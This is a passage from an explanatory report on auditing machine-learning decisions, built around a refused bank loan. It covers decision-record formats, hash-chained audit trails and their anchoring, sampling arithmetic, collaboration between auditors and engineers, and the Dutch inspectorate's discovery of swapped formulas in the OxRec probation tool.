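| Probability of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without (AUC) | 0.761 | 0.717 |
| Share of alarms that were correct, at a setting that detects 80% of cases | 31.8% | 28.3% |
| Warning time before sepsis | 1.71 hours | No meaningful result |

Schwarz concludes that he reproduced the magnitude of the first two results, and the same model performed best. He suspects that his scores were lower because he skipped two tuning steps, so the lower scores are weak evidence that the developers overstated the model's performance. It is also impossible to tell from the scores how much the newer libraries and hardware contributed, since he changed those at the same time.

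The missing warning time is more serious. The evaluation code gave a warning time of zero for every model and database, and Schwarz traced the fault to the labels that mark when a patient has sepsis. For one patient, the published code marked sepsis from the first hour, but a file he got from the developers marked the first six hours as free of it. He suspects an error in the published code and advised the developers to check that they had released the latest version. If their results had included an identifier for the code that produced them, he could probably have found out by comparing the two versions.

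The bank can avoid most of this work by archiving each model file with its software environment. Schwarz published his environments as Docker images, which package a program with the libraries it needs. If the bank has overwritten the March model, retraining may be the only option, but even a successful attempt would prove little about one applicant, because two models with almost the same overall accuracy can still give her 0.34 and 0.29.

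### What a decision record should contain

A common format helps an auditor compare thousands of decisions. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes one with six parts. Applied to the refused loan, they would contain the following:

| Part | Contents for the refused loan |
|---|---|
| Context | Her income, debts and missed payment, with the source and version of each, and a hash of the software's configuration |
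| Logic | The model, its score, the rule that compares the score with 0.30, and the result |
| Boundary | The systems on either side, such as the credit bureau's and the one that writes the letters |
| Quality | Missing inputs, the age of the oldest input and the date of the last calibration check |
| Human override | Who changed the result, from what to what, when and why |
| Time | The time of the decision, a sequence number, hashes and the retention period |

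Only ten fields are compulsory in every record. They cover the version of the format, the decision's identifier and type, the type of logic, the output, whether a human overrode it, the time, the sequence number, the hashes and the level of detail. The inputs and the model version are not among them, so a bank could fill in all ten for every applicant and still be unable to replay any of the scores.

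The format has three levels of detail, and only the upper two require information about the model. For high-risk systems, Solozobov recommends at least the middle level, and the full level for decisions that a human overrode or that triggered an alert. But the middle level abbreviates the logic, so a bank that wants to be able to replay any refusal should choose the full level.

The format also captures too little of what the loan officer did. Because the officer let the refusal stand, the override field would contain "false", and the bank would not have to record who looked at the file or why. Yet the applicant's legal position may depend on whether the officer exercised real judgement. The bank can solve this within the format by recording the review as a separate human decision, which requires a pseudonym for the officer and a reason.

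Developers often log much less than this. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 machine-learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. All of them used or discussed tools for purposes such as fairness, privacy or explainability. The study classified 340 logging statements, the lines of code that write to a log. Of these, 73.2% recorded no metric, only general information such as debugging messages. Another 14.1% recorded training settings, 5.0% performance and 4.4% the model's parameters. None of the statements it could classify recorded a measure of fairness or privacy. Banks may log differently from these open-source projects because they have supervisors to satisfy.

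Foalem and colleagues propose that, besides performance, developers log fairness measures for groups and individuals, privacy settings, explanations and security measures. In their survey, 21 of 22 practitioners agreed that logging fairness was vital for audits, but none reported considering or recording measures of individual fairness, which show whether a model treats similar people alike. The response rate was 0.8%, so the respondents may be unusually interested in the subject.

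This proposal mostly concerns how a model behaves across many people, while Solozobov's format describes one decision at a time. An auditor who has complete decision records and knows each applicant's group can calculate approval rates by group later, but an approval rate can't show why one applicant was refused. A bank that cannot log everything should therefore prioritize decision records.

### Recording approvals and exceptions

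A decision record can identify the limit of 0.30 without showing who approved it. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian propose a trail that puts technical events and human approvals in one sequence. They designed it for language models, but a bank can use it for a credit model with few changes. It has three layers:

- The capture layer consists of small pieces of software that report events. One might report that a training run has ended, another that a new model version has gone live. People enter their own decisions through a form or a command.
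- The store layer adds each event to the end of a log and links it to the previous one with a hash.
- The use layer lets auditors check the log's integrity, filter it by model or date, and export the entries they need as evidence.

Every event has the same core fields: an identifier, a time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a details field, the previous hash, the current hash and, optionally, a digital signature. The shared identifiers let an auditor list every event involving the March model, from the registration of its training data to its replacement.

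Human decisions take three forms: an approval, which might release a model for use; a waiver, which permits a departure from the normal rules; and an attestation, in which somebody vouches for a statement, such as that the tests were complete. Each is recorded as an event with the responsible person, the reason, the scope and any conditions. Suppose bank policy requires a separate test of the model on self-employed applicants, and the head of credit risk waives it until 30 April because there are too few such loans. In October, the auditor can search for expired waivers and ask whether anybody ran the test. An organisation can also treat a deployment event as valid only if an approval came before it.

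Model cards and experiment trackers, which many teams already use, cannot replace the bank's audit trail. A model card is a short document describing a model's purpose, performance and limits. Teams usually compile it by hand for a particular release, so it may describe version 7 accurately but omit a settings change made two weeks later. An experiment tracker automatically records the datasets, code, settings and results of training runs. This helps with retraining, but developers set the tracker up for their own needs, and it often omits who approved a model and on what conditions. Neither tool normally records what happened to an individual applicant, but the bank can still feed information from both into the trail.

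Suppliers may refuse to share their full logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that such a supplier publish a signed reference to an event, along with a few harmless details such as the model's version number and hash. The bank could then confirm that it runs the version the supplier tested, without seeing the training data. The researchers built a small Python library to demonstrate their design but have not yet studied how auditors work with it.

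### How a hash chain protects the trail

The log needs protection because the people it describes may have reason to change it. In the chain used by Ojewale and colleagues, the computer joins the text of each event to the hash of the previous entry and calculates a new hash from the result:

current hash = SHA-256(event + previous hash)

SHA-256 is a public standard procedure that turns a text of any length into a code of 64 characters. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the word GENESIS. Here is a chain with three entries from the loan case, in which invented four-character codes stand for the real hashes:

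| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Current hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Committee approves model version 7 with a limit of 0.30 | GENESIS | a41f |
| 2 | Model scores the application at 0.34; software proposes refusal | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | Loan officer lets the refusal stand | 7c02 | e95b |

Suppose an employee changes the score in entry 2 to 0.43 to make the refusal look clear-cut. When the auditor recalculates the hash of that entry, the result is 3d88 instead of 7c02. If the employee has also replaced the stored 7c02 with 3d88, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still contains 7c02 as its previous hash.

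But an employee who can write to the whole log can also recalculate entry 3, changing its hash to, say, b6d0, so that all three entries are consistent again. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system with a log of this kind, acknowledges this weakness. As long as the same administrators control both the log and the program that checks it, the chain reveals accidental damage and tampering by people with limited access, but not a rewrite by an administrator. If the hash calculation includes a secret key, someone who can write to the log but doesn't have the key can't recalculate the hashes.

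Deleting the end of the log is easier still. If the employee removes entry 3, the officer's review is gone, but the first two entries still form a valid chain. Replaying a plain chain can reveal a missing beginning or middle but not a missing end, so Ojewale and colleagues are only partly right that it can confirm nobody has truncated the trail.

Outside anchoring makes both a rewrite and a cut-off end detectable. The bank regularly gives the latest hash and the entry count to someone who does not control the log. If internal audit received "3 entries, e95b" on the day of the refusal, it can detect the rewritten chain, which ends in b6d0, and the shortened chain, which has only two entries.

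An anchor protects only the entries that existed when the bank made it. *CATP* (2026), a paper on a logging system for AI agents, reports a test with 600 entries and anchors after entries 200 and 400. The log still passed its internal check when cut to 550 entries and when cut to 350. An auditor with the anchor for 400 entries could detect only the cut to 350. More frequent anchors leave fewer entries unprotected, and they are quick to prepare. Preparing one took about 0.18 seconds plus 20 millionths of a second per entry, so a log with a million entries would need about 20 seconds. The test did not measure the additional time or expense of publishing the anchor.

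*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes Nitro, a system with a different defence against truncation. Nitro encrypts the codes that protect the log and keeps changing the keys, so an intruder who removes the latest entries cannot restore the code that matched the shorter log. This works only if the intruder lacks the keys, so it is less useful against the bank's own administrators.

The choice of outside party matters too. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists timestamping services and public transparency logs among the options, and notes that Amazon's CloudTrail protects cloud logs with hashes but requires users to trust Amazon. That is reasonable unless Amazon is a party to the dispute. Similarly, the bank's internal auditors would trust an anchor they hold themselves more than one in the IT department's safe, and an applicant's lawyer might accept only a copy from outside the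 bank.

An outside reviewer, such as a court, could verify the applicant's entry without receiving anyone else's. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arrange the hashes in a tree instead of a chain. The bank then needs to supply only about 20 hashes to prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million, because each doubling of the log adds only one.

Anchoring cannot detect an event that the bank never logged. If the software crashes before it writes entry 3, there is no entry to check and no broken link. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) proposes that a system block each action until it has safely stored the record. The loan software would hold back the refusal letter until the log confirmed the entry, so lending would stop whenever the log failed. A bank that finds this too strict can instead compare the number of letters sent each day with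 the number of decisions in the log. If the software writes the wrong score, neither method can correct it, and the chain preserves the error.

### Storage, privacy and retention

A lender needs little storage to keep full records of its decisions. Solozobov estimates that a full record takes 5 to 20 kilobytes and a minimal one 200 to 500 bytes. A bank with 200,000 loan applications a year would need at most 4 gigabytes for full records. A payment system that makes 1,000 fraud decisions a second would need up to 1.7 terabytes a day, compared with about 43 gigabytes for minimal records. Speed can also be a problem at that scale, because he estimates, but has not measured, that one worker process chaining full records could handle only 3 to 13 a second. Operators of high-volume systems therefore have good reason to keep full records only for risky or unusual decisions, but a bank that did the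 same for loans would save almost no storage and lose the ability to answer some applicants.

Privacy is a harder constraint. Solozobov advises organisations to store personal inputs as hashes by default. The bank can then check whether an income figure is the one the model used, but it cannot run the model on a hash. A plain hash also gives weak protection, since anyone could hash every plausible income and look for a match. The bank can instead keep the real values in a separate encrypted store and put only keyed hashes in the trail. When the retention period ends, it deletes the values or the encryption key. The chain stays intact, but nobody can replay the decision after that.

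The bank therefore has to choose a retention period that lets it re-run decisions, rather than adopt a legal minimum. It makes sense to keep inputs for as long as an applicant or a supervisor can still challenge the decision, if data protection law allows it, and to keep each model for as long as any decision based on it can still be challenged. Storing old models takes little space because one file serves every decision made with that version.

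Detailed logs also record what staff do. Logging when a loan officer opens and closes each file helps an auditor judge whether the officer really reviewed it, but a manager could use the same data to rank officers by speed. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit logs to justify surveillance of workers, and want organisations to record access to the logs.

### Sequence and cause

A complete trail shows the order of events, but not whether one caused another. Suppose the bank introduced a new model on 1 March and its refusal rate rose from 20% to 26% that month. The new model may have caused the rise, or an advertising campaign may have drawn riskier applicants. If the bank kept its old model and all the inputs, the auditor can run the old model on the March applications. If it refuses 25% of them, most of the rise came from the applicants rather than the model.

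No such experiment is possible with the loan officer. If the trail shows that the officer opened the file at 10:02 and confirmed the refusal at 10:03, the officer may have deferred to the score or noticed something in the application that justified a refusal regardless of the score.

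## How do auditors, data scientists and engineers examine a decision together?

Most of the people who can explain the refused loan also built or ran the system that refused it. An auditor needs their explanations but cannot treat them as proof, so each answer has to lead to a record or a test that somebody else can repeat. Suppose the bank's internal audit department starts with the March refusal and then extends its work to all 200,000 loan applications of the past year. A sensible order of work would be this:

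| Step | What the auditor asks | Who answers | What results | How the auditor checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and scope | Which models affected loan decisions during the year? | Product owner, machine-learning engineer | A list of models and versions, with dates | Compare it with deployment records and supplier invoices |
| Criteria | What should the system have done? | Product owner | Credit policy, specification, legal duties, tolerance for replay | Find an approval for each rule that predates the decisions |
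| Walkthrough | What happens to an application between receipt and letter? | Data engineer, data scientist, programmer, loan officer | A diagram that shows where each record arises | Follow a real application through the systems and watch an officer at work |
| Evidence request | Which records exist for every decision? | Data engineer, programmer | A database query and its results | Run the query again and compare the count with the archive of letters |
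| Sampling | Which decisions need examination by hand? | Data engineer, who explains the case numbers | A random list and the seed that produced it | A second auditor draws the list again from the same seed |
| Replay and reperformance | Do the stored model and inputs give the recorded score, and were the inputs right? | Machine-learning engineer, data scientist | New scores, and the auditor's own calculations | Check the model file's hash, then change an input to confirm that the program really calculates |
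| Challenge meeting | What else could explain this difference? | All of them | Agreed facts, disputed points and new evidence | Test each new explanation against the records |
| Report | Are the facts right, and who will fix each fault by when? | Product owner, managers of the technical staff | Findings, causes and agreed actions | A second auditor traces every figure to the working papers |
| Follow-up | Does the fault still occur? | Machine-learning engineer, programmer | Fresh test results | Repeat the original test on decisions made since the repair |

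### From inventory to evidence

The *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024), published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), notes that one service may include several AI systems, and one system several algorithms. The bank's loan service might use one model to predict default, another to flag fraud, and a program that reads incomes from scanned payslips. If that program reads €2,300 as €3,200, an auditor who examines only the credit model will reproduce the decision exactly without noticing that the income is wrong. The bank's inventory may omit the payslip reader because nobody thinks of it as a credit model. The auditor can ask the programmer for a list of every program that sends a value to the loan software and compare it with the inventory.

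The auditor should settle the criteria before seeing any results, because it is tempting to accept a difference once somebody has explained it. ISACA's white paper *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommends a risk and control matrix, which lists each risk beside the controls meant to contain it. For the loan system, one risk is that somebody puts an unapproved model into service. The control might require two people to authorise each release, and the auditor can test it by comparing each deployed model's hash with the hash in its approval.

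How the auditor phrases a question affects what the walkthrough reveals. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) advises against yes-or-no questions, which can turn a checklist into box-ticking. If the auditor asks whether the bank deals with missing incomes, the data engineer can truthfully answer yes. If the auditor instead asks what happens to an application that leaves income blank, the engineer has to explain that the code fills in €2,900. The auditor can then ask the data scientist the same question separately. If the data scientist believes that the software rejects such applications, the auditor has a discrepancy to test.

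The programmer should explain what happens to a score after the model produces it. Clark (2018) warns in *The Machine Learning Audit*, an article for ISACA's journal, of "correction cascades", in which developers add rules on top of a model to repair its weak results. Each rule may be sensible, but after a dozen of them nobody can easily tell whether improving the model will improve the decisions. An auditor who reruns only the model will also miss the rules, which may have decided the case.

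An auditor requesting evidence needs the database query as well as its results. Suppose the data engineer supplies a spreadsheet with 16,395 decisions for March, but the archive contains 16,412 letters. The query might have left out applications that officers handled by hand, or the log might have lost 17 records. If the engineer says that the loan software was down for an hour and officers decided 17 cases on paper, the auditor can look for the outage in the IT department's incident list and ask for the 17 forms.

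### What a sample of 60 decisions can prove

A computer can replay all 200,000 scores, so the auditor does not need to sample them. The auditor uses samples for work that takes a person's time, such as reading an officer's notes or comparing stored inputs with the credit bureau's original files. ISACA updated its guideline on audit sampling along with the 2026 edition of its IT Audit Framework, and says the new text better reflects sampling that relies on data and technology.

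Suppose the auditor draws 60 applications at random and counts as an error any input that differs from the credit bureau's file as the bank received it. None of the 60 has an error. If 5% of all applications had one, each file drawn would have a 95% chance of being clean, and the chance that all 60 were clean would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or 4.6%. Such a lucky draw is unlikely enough for the auditor to rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. The exact limit is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which is about 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of files gives nearly the same answer. The 95% describes the reliability of the method: if the true rate is above the limit, fewer than one in twenty samples of this size will come out clean.

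One error among the 60 files raises the limit to about 7.7%. The auditor would need about 300 files without an error to lower the limit to 1%.

The result is weaker than it sounds. An error rate of 4.9% would still mean almost 10,000 faulty applications a year. A fault that affects one application in 200 would reach 1,000 people, yet a sample of 60 has a 74% chance of missing it. The same sample has a 31% chance of missing a fault that affects every decision during one week of the year.

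Small groups are a bigger problem. If only three of the 60 applicants are self-employed and all three files are clean, the auditor can rule out only error rates above 63% for self-employed people. To address this, the auditor can draw separate samples for the groups and periods that matter, such as each model version or the cases in which an officer overturned the result. The auditor must then weight these samples by the size of each group before estimating an error rate for the whole bank.

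The arithmetic also requires a random sample of files. It fails if the lending department chose the files, or if the auditor replaced any that staff could not find. A sample drawn from the decision log also cannot include decisions that the software never logged.

Even with a perfect sample, an auditor can answer only the question they defined. The refused applicant's file would count as clean because her stored inputs matched the bureau's file, even though that file included somebody else's missed payment. The auditor also can't tell from sixty clean files whether 0.30 was a sensible limit.

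### Recalculating, and arguing about the result

The machine-learning engineer normally has to set up the replay, since the replay requires the old model and its software environment. The auditor should take the model's hash from the approval record rather than from the engineer, and should enter a few altered applications. If the score stays at 0.34 when the auditor doubles the applicant's debts, the program may be looking up stored results instead of calculating them.

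For the reperformance, suppose the credit policy defines the debt-to-income ratio as monthly debt payments divided by income after tax. One applicant in the sample pays €620 a month on debts and earns €2,480 before tax and €2,000 after tax. The auditor's own code gives a ratio of 0.31, but the decision record contains 0.25 because the bank's code divides by income before tax. Replay still reproduces the recorded score exactly because it starts from the stored 0.25.

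The other 59 files show the same discrepancy, so the auditor recalculates the ratio for the whole year and reruns the model with the corrected values. The scores of 1,400 approved applicants rise above 0.30. According to the draft finding, the bank granted 1,400 loans that it would have refused under its own rules.

At the challenge meeting, the data scientist objects that the training data also used income before tax, so the model learned what a ratio of 0.31 means when income is measured that way. If the auditor gives it ratios based on income after tax, the data scientist says, it treats every applicant as more indebted than they are, and the figure of 1,400 is meaningless. The auditor can check this by using the lineage to identify the version of the training code and recalculating the ratio for a few old loans in the training data to see which income it used.

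If the data scientist is right, the finding changes. The model is consistent with its training, but it has never followed the written policy, and neither the validators nor the committee that approved the model noticed. Correcting the loan software alone would make the predictions worse, so the bank has to amend the policy or retrain the model.

An auditor can test an engineer's explanation for a mismatch between recorded and replayed scores. Suppose a score recorded as 0.34 comes out as 0.32 on replay, and the machine-learning engineer attributes the difference to rounding on newer hardware. The auditor can ask the engineer to replay the decision on both the old and new machines. If both give 0.32, something other than the new hardware caused the difference, perhaps the wrong model file.

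For each finding, the report should state which rule applied, what happened instead, why, and with what effect. It should separate failures to follow the specification from doubts about the specification itself, because different people have to resolve them. A programmer can fix a rounding error, but only the product owner and the credit committee can reconsider the 0.30 limit.

To follow up, the auditor repeats the failed test on new decisions, because a closed ticket in the programmers' task list doesn't prove that the problem was fixed. The auditor also asks what the bank did for applicants whom the old code wrongly refused, since correcting the code doesn't change those decisions.

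### Published methods

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed their framework for audits before a product's launch. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection. They specify who should write many of the documents:

| Stage | Work | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Clarify the system's purpose, its likely effects on people and the principles it must respect | Requirements and principles from the product team; an ethical review and a social impact assessment from the auditors |
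| Mapping | Find out who built what and how the parts connect, and begin a list of possible failures | A map of the people involved, a system diagram, interview notes and a review of earlier design documents |
| Artefact collection | Establish which documents exist and which are missing | A checklist from the auditors; model cards and descriptions of the datasets from the product team |
| Testing | Try inputs that are likely to cause failures | Test results, and a chart that rates each risk by likelihood and severity |
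| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and consider whether to launch, change or abandon the product | A repair plan from auditors and engineers together, a file of the design history and a summary report |

The list of possible failures comes from safety engineering, where engineers use it to decide what to test first. Raji and colleagues apply it to two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The auditors would find that it may exclude autistic people, or people from cultures that smile less for photographs, and that 77.8% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. The engineers could add more varied faces and leave the function off unless a customer switches it on. The other client wants to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's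 death, so the auditors might advise the company to cancel the project.

These examples show auditors how to use the framework, but both clients are invented, so they provide no evidence that it catches faults in practice. Raji and colleagues also don't specify how similar a model's performance must be across groups for auditors to accept the model. The design history file is the most useful part of the framework for somebody investigating an old decision. If the bank had kept one, the auditor could look up who proposed the 0.30 limit and which alternatives they rejected.

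The audit catalogue of the five European public audit offices, first published in 2020, covers both the development of systems and systems already in use. The Bundesrechnungshof says the accompanying white paper draws on earlier software audits, pilot audits of machine learning and scientific findings. The offices updated the catalogue in 2023 and have since produced the current version with Brazil's audit office. According to the National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*, the catalogue covers governance and accountability, data quality, model development, evaluation before deployment, change control, and live operation. It provides a checklist of the main risks at each stage, and a separate helper tool lists the controls auditors should expect and helps them collect the evidence.

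To audit four AI systems, Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, combined the 2023 catalogue with a Dutch framework. Its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* gives auditors concrete questions to put to an engineer, such as what the agency logs and how it monitors the logs, who holds administrator rights, who authorises a change to the model, and whether the developers kept training and test data apart. If a supplier runs the system, the auditor asks whether the contract requires logging, backups and access control.

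The Norwegian auditors rated each answer low, medium or high, worth 0, 0.5 or 1 point, and reported the share of points achieved for each principle, such as privacy or transparency. These percentages make agencies easy to compare, but they don't show which answers were rated low. An agency with two high ratings, two medium ones and a low one for logging would get 3 points out of 5, or 60%. An agency with one high rating and four medium ones, including logging, would also get 60%, but would be much better able to reconstruct a decision. Riksrevisjonen calls the result an "activity level" because a low or medium rating may be good enough for some systems.

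Clark, who was a machine-learning auditor at the American bank Capital One, took a different starting point. He proposed that auditors follow the stages by which data scientists themselves work, as set out in CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining. In the loan case, the auditor would examine them in this order:

1. Business understanding: what the bank wanted to predict, and why it chose these inputs.
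2. Data understanding: where the old loans came from, and which inputs move together, as postcode and income may do.
3. Data preparation: how the code filled gaps and put the inputs on a common scale.
4. Modelling: which type of model and settings the data scientist chose, and whether some loans stayed out of the training for later tests.
5. Evaluation: whether the model predicts well and also meets the bank's aims and principles.
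6. Deployment: how the model runs in the loan software, including any rules on top of it.

Clark thinks an auditor can get some assurance from a general review of all six stages, and more if specialists examine each one. A thorough check of preparation, modelling and evaluation usually takes knowledge of programming and statistics. An auditor without that knowledge can still invent applicants, ask the technical staff to run them through the model, and look for odd results. Clark's example combines three kinds of neighbourhood, three income levels and three ethnic groups, which makes 27 applicants, although he gives the total as 84. He would run the same applicants several times to check that the results stay the same.

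This test is inexpensive and needs no personal data, but it has limits. A lawful credit model often has no field for ethnicity, so the auditor cannot vary ethnicity directly and has to look for its influence through inputs such as the postcode. Some invented applicants will also be unlike anyone who applies to the bank.

Clark considers deployment less of a concern for auditors as long as the model delivers the service the business wants. That may be reasonable when auditing how well a model predicts, but it is bad advice when auditing past decisions, because auditors need to know which model version and which limit were in use when each decision was made.

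### Should auditors examine controls or models?

ISACA's 2018 paper advises auditors to "Focus on controls and governance, not algorithms". It compares AI with cloud computing, which auditors learned to audit without studying every network protocol. In ISACA's view, model specialists should audit the algorithms, and a good IT auditor already has most of the skills to assess the rest.

Auditors have strong practical reasons to focus on how a bank tests and approves its models instead of examining each model in detail. A bank may run hundreds of models and have only one auditor who can read their code. A detailed examination of a model in March also loses much of its value when the bank retrains the model in June, whereas a sound procedure for testing and approving models protects every later version. In many banks, validators already examine the models, so the auditor can concentrate on checking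 the validators' work.

Public audit offices ask more of their auditors. The NAO says auditors need to understand common coding languages and model implementations and be able to use suitable software tools. Government bodies often rely on outside suppliers and may take on a model without knowing how to maintain it. They may also have no validators whose work an auditor could review, so the public auditor can be the first independent person to examine how the model works.

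The history of financial auditing supports the public auditors' view. Raji and colleagues recount that when companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual procedures and worked "around the computer". After the Equity Funding scandal and a new anti-corruption law in the 1970s, companies built more controls into their accounting systems, and auditors increasingly had to examine those systems directly.

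Each approach misses some faults, as the loan system shows:

| Fault | Audit of controls and governance | Audit of code and model |
|---|---|---|
| The code uses income before tax, against the policy | Misses it if the approvals are in order | Finds it by recalculation |
| The model overestimates the risk of self-employed applicants | Finds it only if a control requires a test for this group | Finds it by comparing predictions with outcomes |
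| One administrator can rewrite the decision log | Finds it in the list of access rights | Misses it, and may rely on altered records |
| Officers confirm nearly every refusal within seconds | Finds it if the auditor examines how they work | Misses it, because the model is sound |
| The estimated loss of €7,000 per default is out of date | Finds it if the policy requires a yearly review | Misses it if the auditor takes the limit as given |

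In practice the two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. ISACA does want somebody to audit the algorithms, and its paper suggests that auditors test whether a decision seems appropriate given the inputs, which is hard to do from approvals and policies alone. On the public side, Beckstrom is the chief data scientist in the innovation lab of Norway's audit office. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, he asks whether an audit requires highly specialised knowledge of AI models and answers "Not necessarily", provided the agency has ample documentation and staff who understand the model. The AI Standards Hub's entry for the white paper *Auditing machine learning algorithms* likewise assumes some knowledge of quantitative methods but no expert knowledge of machine learning.

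ISACA's guidance has also changed. Its later guide to auditing machine learning covers how data scientists construct inputs and train and evaluate models. *Why ITAF 5 Matters* describes reviews under the previous edition of ISACA's IT Audit Framework as centred on servers, access and change management. *The Future of IT Audit*, an ISACA podcast on the new edition, discusses a shift from testing controls towards assurance about outcomes, and the need for audit teams with stronger data skills. ISACA's practical tools have changed less, and its *Artificial Intelligence Audit Toolkit* is still a library of controls.

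How deeply an audit team should examine a model depends on the question. To decide which of a hundred models deserve attention, an auditor should begin with controls, because they are quick to compare and weak controls suggest where faults are likely. To explain why a bank refused one applicant, somebody on the audit team has to be able to read the code and run the model. Otherwise, the team can report only that the bank had a good procedure and what the data scientist told them.

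### Keeping the examination independent

Auditors can prevent more faults if they join a project early. For example, if nobody stores a model's inputs when it makes a decision, an auditor can't recover them months later. *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes* (Tortosa Illana, Ausín Sánchez and colleagues), a paper from the think tank of Spain's Institute of Internal Auditors, recommends that audit departments take part from the beginning by auditing the design. But an auditor who chooses the log fields may later have to judge that choice. It is safer for the auditor to say what evidence a future audit would need and leave the design to the bank's managers.

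The *Global Internal Audit Standards* presume that auditors are not objective about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. If the audit department has advised on a system, the department's head must confirm that the advice does not compromise the audit and must consider objectivity when choosing staff for it. A department with only one machine-learning specialist may therefore have to hire an outsider.

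Missing documents create a similar conflict. Raji and colleagues let auditors write the documents afterwards or require the product team to do so. This can be the only way to understand an old model. But a description of the March model written in October is a recollection, and if the auditor wrote it, it is not independent evidence. The working papers should record who actually wrote each of these documents and when.

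Builders can mislead an auditor without meaning to. Raji and colleagues point out that designers have an idealised picture of a system, which may differ considerably from how it actually behaves. A data scientist may describe the model as designed, unaware that a programmer later changed how the software rounds its scores. The auditor should therefore ask builders to demonstrate the system as well as describe it, and have a colleague of the builder run the same steps from the documentation. At the challenge meeting, builders should be free to dispute the facts, but the auditor decides what goes into the report.

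Audit departments must collectively have the skills for their work or obtain them, under a standard that Tortosa Illana and colleagues cite. They find that people who combine auditing with AI are hard to recruit, and recommend retraining existing auditors. The alternatives each have a price:

- A data scientist on the audit department's permanent staff answers only to the head of audit, but may have no colleague there who can check the work.
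- A data scientist on loan from the lending department knows the systems, but may have to criticise people who will soon be colleagues again. Somebody who worked on the credit model until June should not audit it in October.
- An outside firm brings experience from other banks, but may hope to sell the bank its own models or advice.

The lead auditor must be able to question the technical work, no matter who does it. One safeguard that takes little effort is to ask a second specialist to repeat a few of the calculations without seeing the first results.

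Auditors also depend less on the builders if they can access the records themselves. Raji and colleagues see direct access to systems as the main advantage of internal auditors, since outsiders may only be able to send inputs to a model and look at the outputs. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* warns that too little access can prevent an external audit altogether. However, internal auditors are less independent because they share an interest with the organisation they examine, and Raji and colleagues worry that their audits could end up serving to protect its reputation.

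It is usually best to give the auditor read-only access to the decision log, the code and the deployment records. The auditor can then write queries without asking an engineer to select the data, and nobody can later accuse the auditor of altering the evidence. Replay requires running the model and changing its inputs, so the technical staff can copy the files to a separate computer, where the auditor checks their hashes. Using a separate computer also prevents a large test from slowing the live loan software.

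The auditor's database account needs access to the original tables. Engineers often give other departments a "view", a stored query that looks like a table but leaves some rows out. If the view hides applications that customers withdrew, the auditor will not see an applicant who gave up after waiting three weeks for a loan officer. The auditor should ask for the definition of every view and compare its row count with that of the table behind it.

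## What have auditors found when they reconstructed real decisions?

In 2025, Dutch inspectors read the source code of the software that probation officers use to estimate who will reoffend. They found that it had been mixing up two formulas since 2018. Nobody had noticed, although both formulas were public and simple enough to check in a spreadsheet. Two earlier investigations of hiring software from the company pymetrics and Apple Card credit decisions, respectively, relied on other kinds of access and found less wrong.

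### Swapped formulas in the Dutch probation service

Probation officers in the Netherlands advise prosecutors, judges and prisons about suspects and offenders, for example on whether a sentence should include compulsory treatment. For each case they must fill in the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool (OxRec), developed by researchers at the University of Oxford. It has 13 questions on topics such as age, previous violence, drug misuse and income. The software uses the answers to calculate the probability that the person will reoffend within one year and within two. A two-year probability below 30% counts as low, from 30% to just under 50% as medium, and 50% or more as high. Violent reoffending has a separate score, with thresholds of 10% and 30%.

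Officers used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and its results reach the courts. The Justice and Security Inspectorate found 97 published rulings that mention it, according to the inspectorate's February 2026 report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*.

The developers trained OxRec on data about 37,100 Swedish prisoners. They used Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s for estimating how soon an event will happen. Every answer has a fixed weight, and the computer adds up a person's weights to get a total, *L*. In the standard form of such a model, the probability of reoffending is then

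1 − *S*^(*e*^*L*)

where *S* is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend in the period, and *e* is about 2.718. The Dutch version has one formula for prisoners and another for everybody else.

The inspectors worked from January to October 2025. They obtained the source code, the version history and the functional design, a document that specifies what the software should do. They questioned the service's IT staff, chief data officer, directors and privacy officers, interviewed five probation officers and studied the training material. Comparing the code with the developers' publications, they found three faults:

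- The software applied the prisoners' formula to people who were not in prison, and the other formula to prisoners. It therefore overestimated the risk for the first group and underestimated it for the second.
- It treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they had not been in prison. Because of the swap, they received the prisoners' formula after all, so the two mistakes cancelled out.
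- For reoffending of any kind, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The third fault is small, but it can change a person's risk category. For example, if a hypothetical person's risk would be 33% without a drug problem, drug misuse raises it to 50.8% (high) with the correct weight but only 48.7% (medium) with the wrong one.

The second fault complicates the repair, because correcting only the swap would give short-term prisoners the wrong formula for the first time. State Secretary Rutte told parliament in a letter, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), that the service had repaired the swap in autumn 2025 and made some other adjustments, which he did not list. He also promised a complete check of the software before anyone uses OxRec again. The service needs that check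 because a test designed only to confirm that the swap was repaired could miss the new error for short-term prisoners.

### How many scores were wrong?

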